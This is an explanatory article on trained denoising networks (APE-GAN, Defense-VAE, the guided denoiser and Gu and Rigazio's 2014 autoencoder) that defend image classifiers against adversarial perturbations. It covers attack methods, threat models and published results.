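# Trained Denoising Networks as a Defense Against Adversarial Images: APE-GAN, Defense-VAE and the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser

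## What is an adversarial purifier, and against whom is it meant to defend?

An adversarial purifier is a neural network that sits in front of an image classifier and is meant to undo deliberate tampering with the input images. The tampering is usually too slight for a person to notice, yet it can make an accurate classifier fail on most of the images it receives. From 2014 onward, several research groups trained purifiers on pairs of tampered and untampered images. Better-known examples include APE-GAN and the High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser, both from 2017, and Defense-VAE, from 2018. These three papers reported that purification restored much of the accuracy that classifiers had lost to the attacks. The significance of such results depends on what the attacker knew, and papers on these purifiers use the same terms for quite different attackers.

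### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier f takes an image x, a list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

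A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, which is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. Most attacks use the same loss but keep the weights fixed and change the image to raise it.

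An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define it more precisely as a changed image x′ that the classifier f misclassifies and whose distance from the original x, under some chosen measure, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if f assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

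Three measures of distance between images are common. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. MNIST, the standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, consists of 28-by-28 greyscale images. Flipping one of an image's 784 pixels from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 under every measure. Shifting all of its pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1.

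Experiments on purifiers mostly fix the budget in L∞, either on the 0–1 scale or as n/255, since an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. What counts as small depends on the dataset. In *APE-GAN*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) ran one of their attacks at 0.3 on MNIST, at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and at 8/255, about 0.03, on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The MNIST budget looks very large, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an MNIST pixel essentially encodes ink or no ink, so a person can still read the digit. None of these measures tracks human vision exactly. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets represent real threats poorly, but keep them because the definition is exact enough to test and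 because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to an image can mislead a neural network because the network behaves almost linearly. Consider a single unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with n, while the L∞ distance stays at ε. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so such a shift of 4/255 in each input changes the sum as much as moving about 4,200 inputs of average weight from their minimum to their maximum value.

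### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies this idea to a whole network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and takes one step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

This takes a single backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.1, it raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10.

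Kurakin and colleagues refined the method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Their attack takes many small steps of size α and, after each one, clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. Researchers call it iterated FGSM, IFGSM or the basic iterative method.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)) )

where Π returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point inside the budget instead of from x, and restart it many times. On each of five test images they ran 100,000 restarts and found that the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They conjectured from this that a network which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.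 PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in late 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, works without a fixed budget. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier output a chosen label t, by minimizing

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

where g is zero or negative exactly when the classifier answers t. In Carlini and Wagner's preferred version, g is the gap between the largest other logit and the logit of t. The constant c balances the size of the change against the success of the attack. They find it by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 candidate values, which makes the attack slow and strong. A further setting, the confidence κ, makes the search continue until t leads by a margin. With κ = 0 the search can stop at an image barely across the boundary between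 two classes, and almost any disturbance to such an image, a purifier's included, may carry it back. High accuracy on C&W images that someone computed with κ = 0 on a different model is therefore weaker evidence than the attack's reputation suggests.

### Training a purifier

A purifier D takes an image and returns an image of the same size. Together with the classifier f, it forms the defended model, f(D(x)). If D works, its output for an adversarial image x′ is close enough to the clean image x that f assigns it the same label as x.

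To train a purifier D, the defender collects clean images, runs one or more attacks against a classifier to make attacked copies, and fits D to minimize the average distance between D(x′) and x, where x is a clean image and x′ is its attacked copy. The basic version of this training doesn't use the class labels. The defender can make an almost unlimited number of pairs by varying the attack settings. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, made twelve attacked copies of each training image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, turned 30,000 ImageNet photographs into 210,000 attacked ones. The designs differ in the kind of network they use for D and in how they measure distance. APE-GAN and Defense-VAE mainly compare images, while the guided denoiser compares the classifier's responses to them.

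Random noise would be a poor substitute for the attacked copies. Noise that averages to zero has no expected effect on a weighted sum, because its contributions tend to cancel, while an attacker's add up. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training. The same reasoning should also hold for a denoiser trained only on random noise.

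Purifiers are appealing largely because they leave the classifier unchanged and can need little training. Liao and colleagues trained theirs in fewer than 30 passes over 210,000 images, whereas the method they compared it with, training the classifier itself on attacked images, had taken about 200 passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million. One purifier may also protect several classifiers. They put a denoiser trained with Inception v3, a Google image classifier, in front of a ResNet, another widely used design. On images attacked at 16/255, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, almost level with the 72.9% it reached behind a denoiser trained for it. However, the attacks in that comparison targeted Inception v3, so it did not test the defense against attacks aimed at the ResNet.

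*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), Defense-GAN and PixelDefend instead fit a model to clean images alone and use it to make each incoming image look more like a clean one. The defender doesn't have to guess which attacks will come, but the model can't learn about the perturbations from attacked copies. Adversarial training needs no separate network because the defender trains the classifier itself on attacked images. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, this cut the error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it requires retraining the classifier.

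### What the attacker knows

An accuracy figure for a defended model is hard to interpret without knowing which model the attacker computed the images on. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) give the formal reason in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Robustness depends on the loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget. An actual attack may not find that image, so the loss it produces can't exceed the worst-case loss and may be lower. They call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. High accuracy may therefore mean that few adversarial examples exist, or only that the attack failed to find them.

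An oblivious attacker knows the classifier f and attacks it without knowing about the purifier. Liao and colleagues tested this case by computing FGSM and four-step iterated FGSM images on Inception v3 alone and then passing them through the denoiser.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes images on one model and uses them against another. This often works, because classifiers with different designs and training data tend to fail on the same adversarial images. Liao and colleagues computed their second test set on Inception v4, which they had not used to make the training images. The attack was weaker when the model changed. At 16/255, the undefended Inception v3 classified 41.0% of these images correctly, compared with 14.4% of the images computed on Inception v3 itself. Uesato and colleagues observe that the oblivious test has the same weakness, since it computes images on f and uses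 them against f(D(x)). A defended model can pass it because its weak points differ from those of the bare classifier.

A grey-box attacker knows the classifier and knows that a purifier protects it, and may know how the purifier was trained, but doesn't have the purifier's weights. Such an attacker can train a similar purifier and use it to craft the attack. Meng and Chen defended against this by training several autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it), penalizing them for resembling one another, and picking one at random at run time. Accuracy on C&W images was 80% against a grey-box attacker and 0% when the attacker had the autoencoder's weights.

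A white-box attacker knows the whole defense, including the purifier's weights. Because the purifier D is differentiable, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss through f(D(x)) as if it were a single classifier. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the guided denoiser and classifier together and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

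Researchers disagree about which of these attackers a defender should plan for. Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, so defenses against attackers without access to the model are more desirable. Meng and Chen consider white-box robustness very difficult to achieve and propose the grey-box setting as a workable goal. Carlini and colleagues instead apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which requires a design to hold up even if the opponent knows how it works. They allow a small secret, provided that the defender can replace it easily and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A purifier's weights are hard to replace because new ones require another training run, though a random choice among many purifiers comes somewhat closer to meeting that condition. Carlini and colleagues call stopping an oblivious attacker "an absolute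 bare-minimum" that in no way suggests the defense will survive further attack.

Several papers on purifiers describe tests against oblivious attackers as "white-box". Shen and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the target model, meaning the classifier without the purifier. Li and Ji use the term the same way for FGSM and C&W attacks. Liao and colleagues also use it this way, but admit in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term. They cite Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which classifies attackers on detectors of adversarial images by how much they know. Meng and Chen use "blackbox" for an attacker who has the whole classifier and lacks only the defense's parameters.

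| Work | Its own label | What the attacker has | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | white-box | the classifier | oblivious |
| Li and Ji | white-box | the classifier | oblivious |
| Li and Ji | black-box | a substitute classifier | transfer |
| Liao and colleagues | white-box | the classifier | oblivious |
| Liao and colleagues | black-box | a different classifier | transfer |
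| Meng and Chen | blackbox | the classifier | oblivious |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* | limited-knowledge | the classifier and the defense's training method | grey-box |
| *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* | perfect-knowledge | the classifier and the defense's weights | white-box |

The confusion continued after these papers. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) found that there was little formal study of what attackers know and that threat models were hard to compare.

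## What did the first trained denoiser show in 2014?

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), Gu and Rigazio of Panasonic's Silicon Valley laboratory trained a small network to turn attacked digits back into clean ones. They reported that it repaired more than 90% of the errors the attack had caused. They also reported that when they attacked the network and the classifier together, the combined model was easier to fool than the classifier alone. This became the main objection to purifiers, and attackers raised it again in 2017 and 2018 against much larger ones.

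### The attack and the measure of distortion

Their attack came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the smallest change r that makes the classifier output l, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues minimized a substitute with L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine:

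c·‖r‖ + J(x + r, l)

A larger c keeps the change smaller but gives less weight to reaching the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a suitable c for each image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used a single c for each classifier, chosen to keep the changes small while the classifier still got at least 99% of the attacked images wrong.

This attack has no budget and fools every classifier almost every time, so error rates say little about which classifier is more robust. Gu and Rigazio compared the average distortion instead:

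√( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

For an MNIST digit, n is 784, so the distortion is the L2 distance divided by 28. A higher distortion is better for the defender. Gu and Rigazio's formula omits the square root, but their values are close to those of Szegedy and colleagues, who include it. Their values are also close to those in a later replication. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a mean distortion of 0.089 for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, compared with Gu and Rigazio's 0.087.

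All the experiments used MNIST and four classifiers. N100-100-10 and N200-200-10 were plain networks, the first with two hidden layers of 100 units and the second with two of 200. AE400-10 was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, and ConvNet was a small convolutional network. The four classifiers misclassified between 0.9% and 2.0% of clean test digits and at least 99.6% of attacked ones.

### Blur, noise and the autoencoder

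Before training a denoiser, Gu and Rigazio tried disturbing the attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" near ordinary images. If the pockets were tiny, a small random change should move an image out of them. Blurring the images with a kernel of size 5 cut the error of N100-100-10 on attacked digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, but raised its error on clean digits from 1.8% to 2.6%. A kernel of size 11 cut ConvNet's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its clean error from 0.9% to 4.0%. Adding Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) to both the image and the hidden layers let ConvNet correctly classify a little over 35% of the attacked digits, with a similar rise in clean error.

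They concluded that the regions of wrong answers are fairly large and continuous, and that the perturbations lie mostly in fine detail, which blurring removes. Goodfellow and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the regions by moving a digit further and further along the sign of the gradient. The wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

The autoencoder did far better than blur or noise. It had 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by layers of 256, 128 and 256 units and 784 outputs. Gu and Rigazio trained it to map attacked training digits to the originals and clean digits to themselves. They then tested it on attacked test digits, including ones made to fool classifiers other than the one used for its training. Each row of the table gives the classifier used to make the attacked training digits, and each column gives the classifier under attack, which also labels the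 purified digits.

| Error on attacked digits after purification | N100-100-10 under attack | N200-200-10 under attack | AE400-10 under attack | ConvNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on N100-100-10 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Trained on N200-200-10 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Trained on AE400-10 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| Trained on ConvNet | 5.2% | 5.4% | 9.2% | 2.6% |

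Without the autoencoder, all of these error rates were about 100%. On clean digits, the autoencoder raised error slightly, from 0.9% to 1.1% for ConvNet and from about 1.8% to 2.1% for N100-100-10. Changing the classifier made almost no difference among the three networks without convolutions, but switching between one of them and ConvNet left two to four times as many errors.

The attacked images themselves transfer much less readily between networks of this kind. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, digits perturbed to fool a 100-100-10 network raised the error of a 200-200-10 network to only 6.6%. The autoencoder had therefore learned something about the perturbations that doesn't depend much on which classifier they were meant to fool. How far this extends is less clear, because the same attack algorithm produced both the training and the test images, and every attack was oblivious.

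Gu and Rigazio then trained an autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise added to clean digits, without using any attacked digits. With σ = 0.1, error on attacked digits was 5.0% for N100-100-10, 4.9% for N200-200-10, 11.5% for AE400-10 and 9.1% for ConvNet. With σ = 0.5, it rose to between 10.0% and 16.3%. They considered the σ = 0.1 version almost as good as an autoencoder trained on attacked digits. That is fair when the attacks used in training came from a different kind of classifier, but an autoencoder trained on attacks from the classifier being tested left only a quarter to a half as many errors.

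Even so, the result is surprising, because training on random noise had done little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier. But a classifier can let the noise cancel out, whereas a denoiser has to remove it pixel by pixel and so has to learn what a clean digit looks like. The attacks were also smaller, with an average distortion between 0.084 and 0.098, about the same size as the noise at σ = 0.1, while Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by 0.25. Gu and Rigazio took the success of both autoencoders as evidence that the perturbations have a simple, easily exploited structure. Other researchers later used Gaussian noise to train denoisers that come with a mathematical guarantee.

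### Attacking the autoencoder and the classifier together

Gu and Rigazio then ran the same L-BFGS attack on the autoencoder and classifier as a single network. With the autoencoder added, the average distortion needed to fool ConvNet fell from 0.095 to 0.038. It fell from 0.098 to 0.043 for AE400-10, from 0.084 to 0.049 for N100-100-10, and from 0.087 to 0.051 for N200-200-10. For ConvNet, the total L2 change needed fell from about 2.7 to about 1.1, and a change of 1.1 is roughly what it takes to turn a single pixel from black to white.

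They reported that the autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness, but gave no figures. They also thought the problem was general, since an attacker can pass the gradient back through any preprocessing step and find new adversarial examples. They believed that some perturbation will always fool a classifier, and that a defense can only increase the size of the smallest one that does. The autoencoder had instead reduced it.

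The size of the drop suggests that the autoencoder, which was trained to shrink one kind of perturbation, was magnifying another. An attack on ConvNet alone has to change a clean digit by about 0.095. If the autoencoder returns clean digits unchanged, then to fool the two networks together, the attacker still has to move the autoencoder's output about that far from the clean digit. A change of 0.038 at the input was enough, so the autoencoder must have enlarged it about 2.5 times. This is only an estimate, because the autoencoder alters clean digits a little and may move some of them closer to a wrong label.

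Szegedy and colleagues had already described a way to limit such growth. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a well-known ImageNet classifier, they calculated upper bounds between 2.75 and 11 for individual layers. Putting an autoencoder in front multiplies the product by the autoencoder's own constant, which can't be below 1 if it reproduces clean digits faithfully, because it has to keep different digits as far apart as they were. Such an autoencoder therefore can't improve the bound. It may still resist attacks, since Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

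### Was the missing classification objective to blame?

Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had more blind spots because it learned to rebuild images without knowledge of the classification task. They saw this as a reason to train the whole network end to end. They blamed imperfect training for the results of the autoencoder trained on noise. They did not test either explanation, but later work is relevant to the first.

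Lack of training on the classification task is not the whole problem, because a denoiser trained on the classifier's outputs can also fail. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019) tested the guided denoiser, which is trained this way, on MNIST. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3, computed through the denoiser and the classifier together, accuracy was 1.3%, compared with 1.6% for the undefended classifier. The C&W attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The guided denoiser had been trained only on attacks computed beforehand against the undefended classifier.

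Li and colleagues then kept the classifier fixed and trained an autoencoder to lower the classifier's loss on attacked digits, computing new attacks through both networks throughout training. Accuracy was 94.8% against PGD and 82.7% against C&W. The loss function also differed, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the new attacks.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) came closer to isolating it in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They found that adding a purifier to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers could make them less robust to a white-box attacker. They then retrained the guided denoiser and another purifier with the original loss functions, but on attacks computed through the purifier and classifier together. This improved robustness considerably, though some of the harm remained.

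Zhou and colleagues attribute the rest to the purifier's own vulnerability. In one of their tests, the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) between attacked and clean images was 7.51 before purification and 18.68 after, about 2.5 times as far. This ratio matches the estimate for ConvNet, probably by coincidence since the dataset and distance measure differ, but the direction is the same.

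Gu and Rigazio were therefore right that learning to rebuild images isn't enough. Knowledge of the classifier isn't enough either, because the purifier also has to train on attacks aimed at the defended model.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio's own solution was to drop the separate autoencoder and make the classifier less sensitive to its input. The idea came from the contractive autoencoder, which pays a penalty during training whenever small changes in the input cause large changes in its hidden units. Applied to a classifier with input x and output y, the training objective becomes

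J + λ‖∂y/∂x‖

where ∂y/∂x, the Jacobian, is the table of how much each output changes with each input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The full Jacobian is expensive to compute during training, so they penalized each layer separately:

J + Σⱼ λⱼ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, and h₀ is the image. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so keeping each one small also keeps the product small. But this makes every layer insensitive to changes in its input, even where a later layer would have cancelled the change, and Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that this limits what the network can learn. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested a similar penalty on each layer's Lipschitz bound.

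They called the result a Deep Contractive Network. The next table compares the average distortion for this network, the same classifier trained normally, and the classifier behind its autoencoder.

| Classifier | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, behind autoencoder | Distortion, contractive penalty | Clean error, alone → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 | 1.8% → 2.3% |
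| N200-200-10 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 1.6% → 2.0% |
| AE400-10 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| ConvNet | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.9% → 1.2% |

The penalty raised the distortion by 8% to 27%, and by 12% for ConvNet. The attack still fooled every network on all of the images. Simpler methods achieved much of the same gain. On N200-200-10, adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training gave a distortion of 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty, with the same 2.0% clean error. Combining the penalty with noise on the input raised the distortion to 0.108, with a clean error of 2.2%. The similarity is unsurprising because training with very small noise is mathematically equivalent to penalizing the full Jacobian. Gu and Rigazio preferred the penalty because training with noise needs many more passes over the data.

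A stronger attack might have erased these gains. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the C&W attack fooled an undefended convolutional MNIST network with a mean L2 distance of 2.05, or a distortion of about 0.073, even though it had to reach a label chosen in advance. Gu and Rigazio's attack needed 0.095 on their ConvNet. The networks aren't identical, but the gap of about 0.022 is twice the 0.011 that the penalty added. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks have appeared since the Deep Contractive Network.

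In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues credited Gu and Rigazio with some of the first steps towards models that resist adversarial perturbations, but added that no model had yet managed it while keeping the best accuracy on clean images. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa were more critical in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018). They grouped the method with defenses that tend towards gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They also objected that the penalty flattens the network only around its training images, so the network may still assign confident labels to meaningless noise further away.

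## How do APE-GAN and Defense-VAE map an attacked image back to a clean one?

APE-GAN and Defense-VAE work on the same principle as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, but they use newer kinds of network and were tested on colour images as well as digits. Neither group discussed the 2014 finding that such a network can make the defended model easier to fool. Shen and colleagues, who developed APE-GAN at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, presented using a trained network to remove perturbations as a new idea and did not cite Gu and Rigazio. Li and Ji, who developed Defense-VAE at Georgia State University, cited them only among defenses that add a penalty to the classifier's training, which describes Gu and Rigazio's Deep Contractive Network but not their autoencoder.

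### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image. The discriminator R takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training set and not from G. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, give the standard objective, which G tries to minimize and R tries to maximize:

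E[log R(x)] + E[log(1 − R(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images x and the second over random inputs z. R does well when it gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. G does well when R gives its images a high probability. In theory, training ends when G's images have the same distribution as the real ones, and R can then do no better than give every image a probability of one half. In practice, GANs are hard to train, partly because one network can become so much better than the other that the weaker one stops learning.

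### How APE-GAN works

APE-GAN is short for "adversarial perturbation elimination with GAN". Shen and colleagues replaced the GAN generator's usual input, random numbers z, with an attacked image x′, so the generator corrects an existing image instead of creating a new one. The discriminator learns to tell restored images G(x′) from clean images x. After training, the defender keeps only the generator, which becomes the purifier D in the defended model f(D(x)).

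APE-GAN's generator is small. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 it has two convolutional layers that each halve the image's height and width, followed by two layers that restore the original size. The last layer keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. For ImageNet the generator has three layers of each kind, and the images are 256 by 256 pixels. The classifiers expect other sizes, so Shen and colleagues resized the images to fit.

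The generator's loss has two parts:

0.7 · (mean squared pixel error) + 0.3 · (adversarial loss)

The pixel error is the average of (x − G(x′))² over all pixels. The adversarial loss is −log R(G(x′)), plus a constant that doesn't affect training. It falls as the discriminator gives the restored image a higher probability of being clean. Shen and colleagues adapted this combination from SRGAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs.

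The two parts of the loss correct each other's weaknesses. When an attacked image could have come from several clean ones, the squared error is lowest for their average, which is blurred and looks like none of them. The discriminator penalizes such images. But it scores each image without the original, so a generator that turned attacked 3s into convincing 8s might still score well. Only the pixel error compares each output with its original. Shen and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained GAN produces images with the same distribution as clean ones, and that this coincides with removing the perturbation. But the outputs can match that distribution even if some no longer show the original digit, and the classifier would then give the wrong answer.

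The weights, 0.7 on the pixel error and 0.3 on the adversarial loss, don't show which term matters more, because the two terms are on different scales. With MNIST's budget of 0.3, an image that the generator left unchanged would have a pixel error of at most 0.09, or 0.063 after weighting. When the discriminator is undecided, the adversarial loss is about 0.69, or 0.21 after weighting. With ImageNet's budget of 8/255, the weighted pixel error starts below 0.001. These values don't settle the question either, because training depends on how steeply each term changes, not on its value. Shen and colleagues report no run with either term alone.

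The discriminator's loss, as Shen and colleagues print it, is

−Σ [log R(x) + log R(G(x′))]

which seems to lack the usual "1 −" in the second term. A discriminator that minimized this would give every image a probability of 1 and so would teach the generator nothing. The standard form is

−Σ [log R(x) + log(1 − R(G(x′)))]

The omission is almost certainly a writing error, since Shen and colleagues state the standard GAN objective correctly earlier in the paper and describe a discriminator that separates clean images from restored ones.

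Shen and colleagues made all the attacked training images with FGSM, using the same perturbation budget for each dataset as in the FGSM test images. They used the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 50,000 random ImageNet photographs. Training took 2 passes over the data for MNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. The discriminator tended to learn faster than the generator, so they updated the generator twice for each discriminator update.

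They describe it as an advantage that this training requires no knowledge of the classifier's architecture or weights. Neither loss includes the classifier, but FGSM needs the gradient of some classifier, so the defender still has to choose one to produce the training images.

### What APE-GAN achieved

Shen and colleagues report error rates, so lower numbers are better for the defender. Each cell gives the error of the classifier alone, followed by its error when APE-GAN processes the images first.

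| Dataset | Clean images | FGSM images | C&W images (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8% → 1.2% | 96.3% → 2.8% | 100% → 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.9% → 10.3% | 77.8% → 26.4% | 100% → 30.5% |
| ImageNet | 22.9% → 24.0% | 72.9% → 40.1% | 99.7% → 26.1% |

The classifiers differ within each row. On CIFAR-10, the C&W attack targeted Carlini and Wagner's own network, which misclassifies 20.2% of clean images, while the FGSM attack targeted a DenseNet, which misclassifies 9.9%. With APE-GAN, the first network's error on C&W images was about 10 percentage points higher than its error on clean images, and the DenseNet's error on FGSM images was about 17 points higher.

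On ImageNet, the error on purified C&W images was only 2.1 points higher than on purified clean images, even though C&W is usually the stronger attack. This is probably partly because Shen and colleagues ran it with κ = 0, which produces images that are easy to disturb. They also had to store the attacked images as floating-point numbers, because rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degraded them.

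That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary of a simplified version of the classifier, also looks for the smallest change that fools it. DeepFool's ImageNet images still caused 45.9% errors after purification, and L-BFGS images caused 42.9%. Shen and colleagues computed both sets on a ResNet-50, which misclassifies 24.4% of clean images, but used Inception v3 for FGSM and C&W. They don't explain the gap, and the classifier, the attack and the resizing could all have contributed.

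APE-GAN also did less well on attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount and on FGSM images with larger perturbation budgets than it was trained on.

In these tests, adversarial training did worse than APE-GAN on digits but better on CIFAR-10. On digits attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.3, an adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of 6.6%, compared with 2.8% for APE-GAN and 2.6% for the two together. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the error rate was 12.2% for adversarial training, 26.4% for APE-GAN and 23.7% for the two together, so putting APE-GAN in front of the adversarially trained classifier nearly doubled its error.

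In an independent test on CIFAR-10, Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *CAP-GAN*, placed their own implementation of APE-GAN in front of a ResNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.8% to 84.2%, a loss of 8.6 points, compared with 0.4 points in the original paper. On FGSM images computed against the classifier alone with a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy was 49.5%, whereas Shen and colleagues had reported the equivalent of 73.6% with a budget about three times as large. The classifier, the code and possibly the training settings differed, and Kang and colleagues were presenting a rival purifier, so their version of APE-GAN may not have been the best possible. Even so, the differences are large enough to make the original CIFAR-10 figures a doubtful guide to what other defenders could expect.

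### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each image to a probability distribution over lists of numbers, rather than to a single list as an ordinary autoencoder does. Its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the list. The VAE then draws a random list z from that distribution by computing z = μ + σ·η, where η is noise from a standard bell curve, and the decoder turns z into an image.

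The training loss, which Li and Ji write out before they modify it, has two terms:

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the distribution that the encoder gives for the image x, p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to x when it starts from z, and p(z) is a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder's image is unlike x. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For bell curves it has a simple form:

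½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, and it grows as the encoder moves away from those values. It keeps the encoder from shrinking each σ almost to zero and giving each training image a point of its own. The distributions for different images therefore overlap, so nearby values of z have to decode to similar images.

Training would ideally maximize the probability that the model gives to the image x, but that requires an average over every possible z, which takes too long to compute. The two terms of the loss add up to an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability, so training minimizes their sum instead.

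### How Defense-VAE works

A VAE trained in the normal way on attacked images would learn to reproduce them, perturbation included. Li and Ji therefore gave the encoder the attacked image x′ and asked the decoder for the clean image x:

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL( q(z | x′) ‖ p(z) ), with z drawn from q(z | x′)

This is still a valid bound on the probability of the clean image, because the bound holds for any distribution over z, including one the encoder computes from x′.

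On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, Defense-VAE's encoder reduces 784 pixels to 128 means and 128 spreads, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from 128 numbers. The middle layer of APE-GAN's generator, by contrast, holds 7 × 7 × 128 = 6,272 values for a digit, eight times the number of pixels, so the generator could in principle pass an image through almost unchanged. Defense-VAE's compression probably removes much of the fine detail that contains a perturbation, but it also removes detail that a classifier may need.

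Li and Ji trained the network on more varied attacks than Shen and colleagues had used. They made the twelve attacked copies of each image using three attacks at four settings each. FGSM and RAND+FGSM used budgets ε of 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, and C&W used learning rates of 6, 8, 10 and 12. RAND+FGSM first moves every pixel up or down at random by a small step α, then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α. For MNIST this makes 720,000 attacked images, and training took about five passes over the data.

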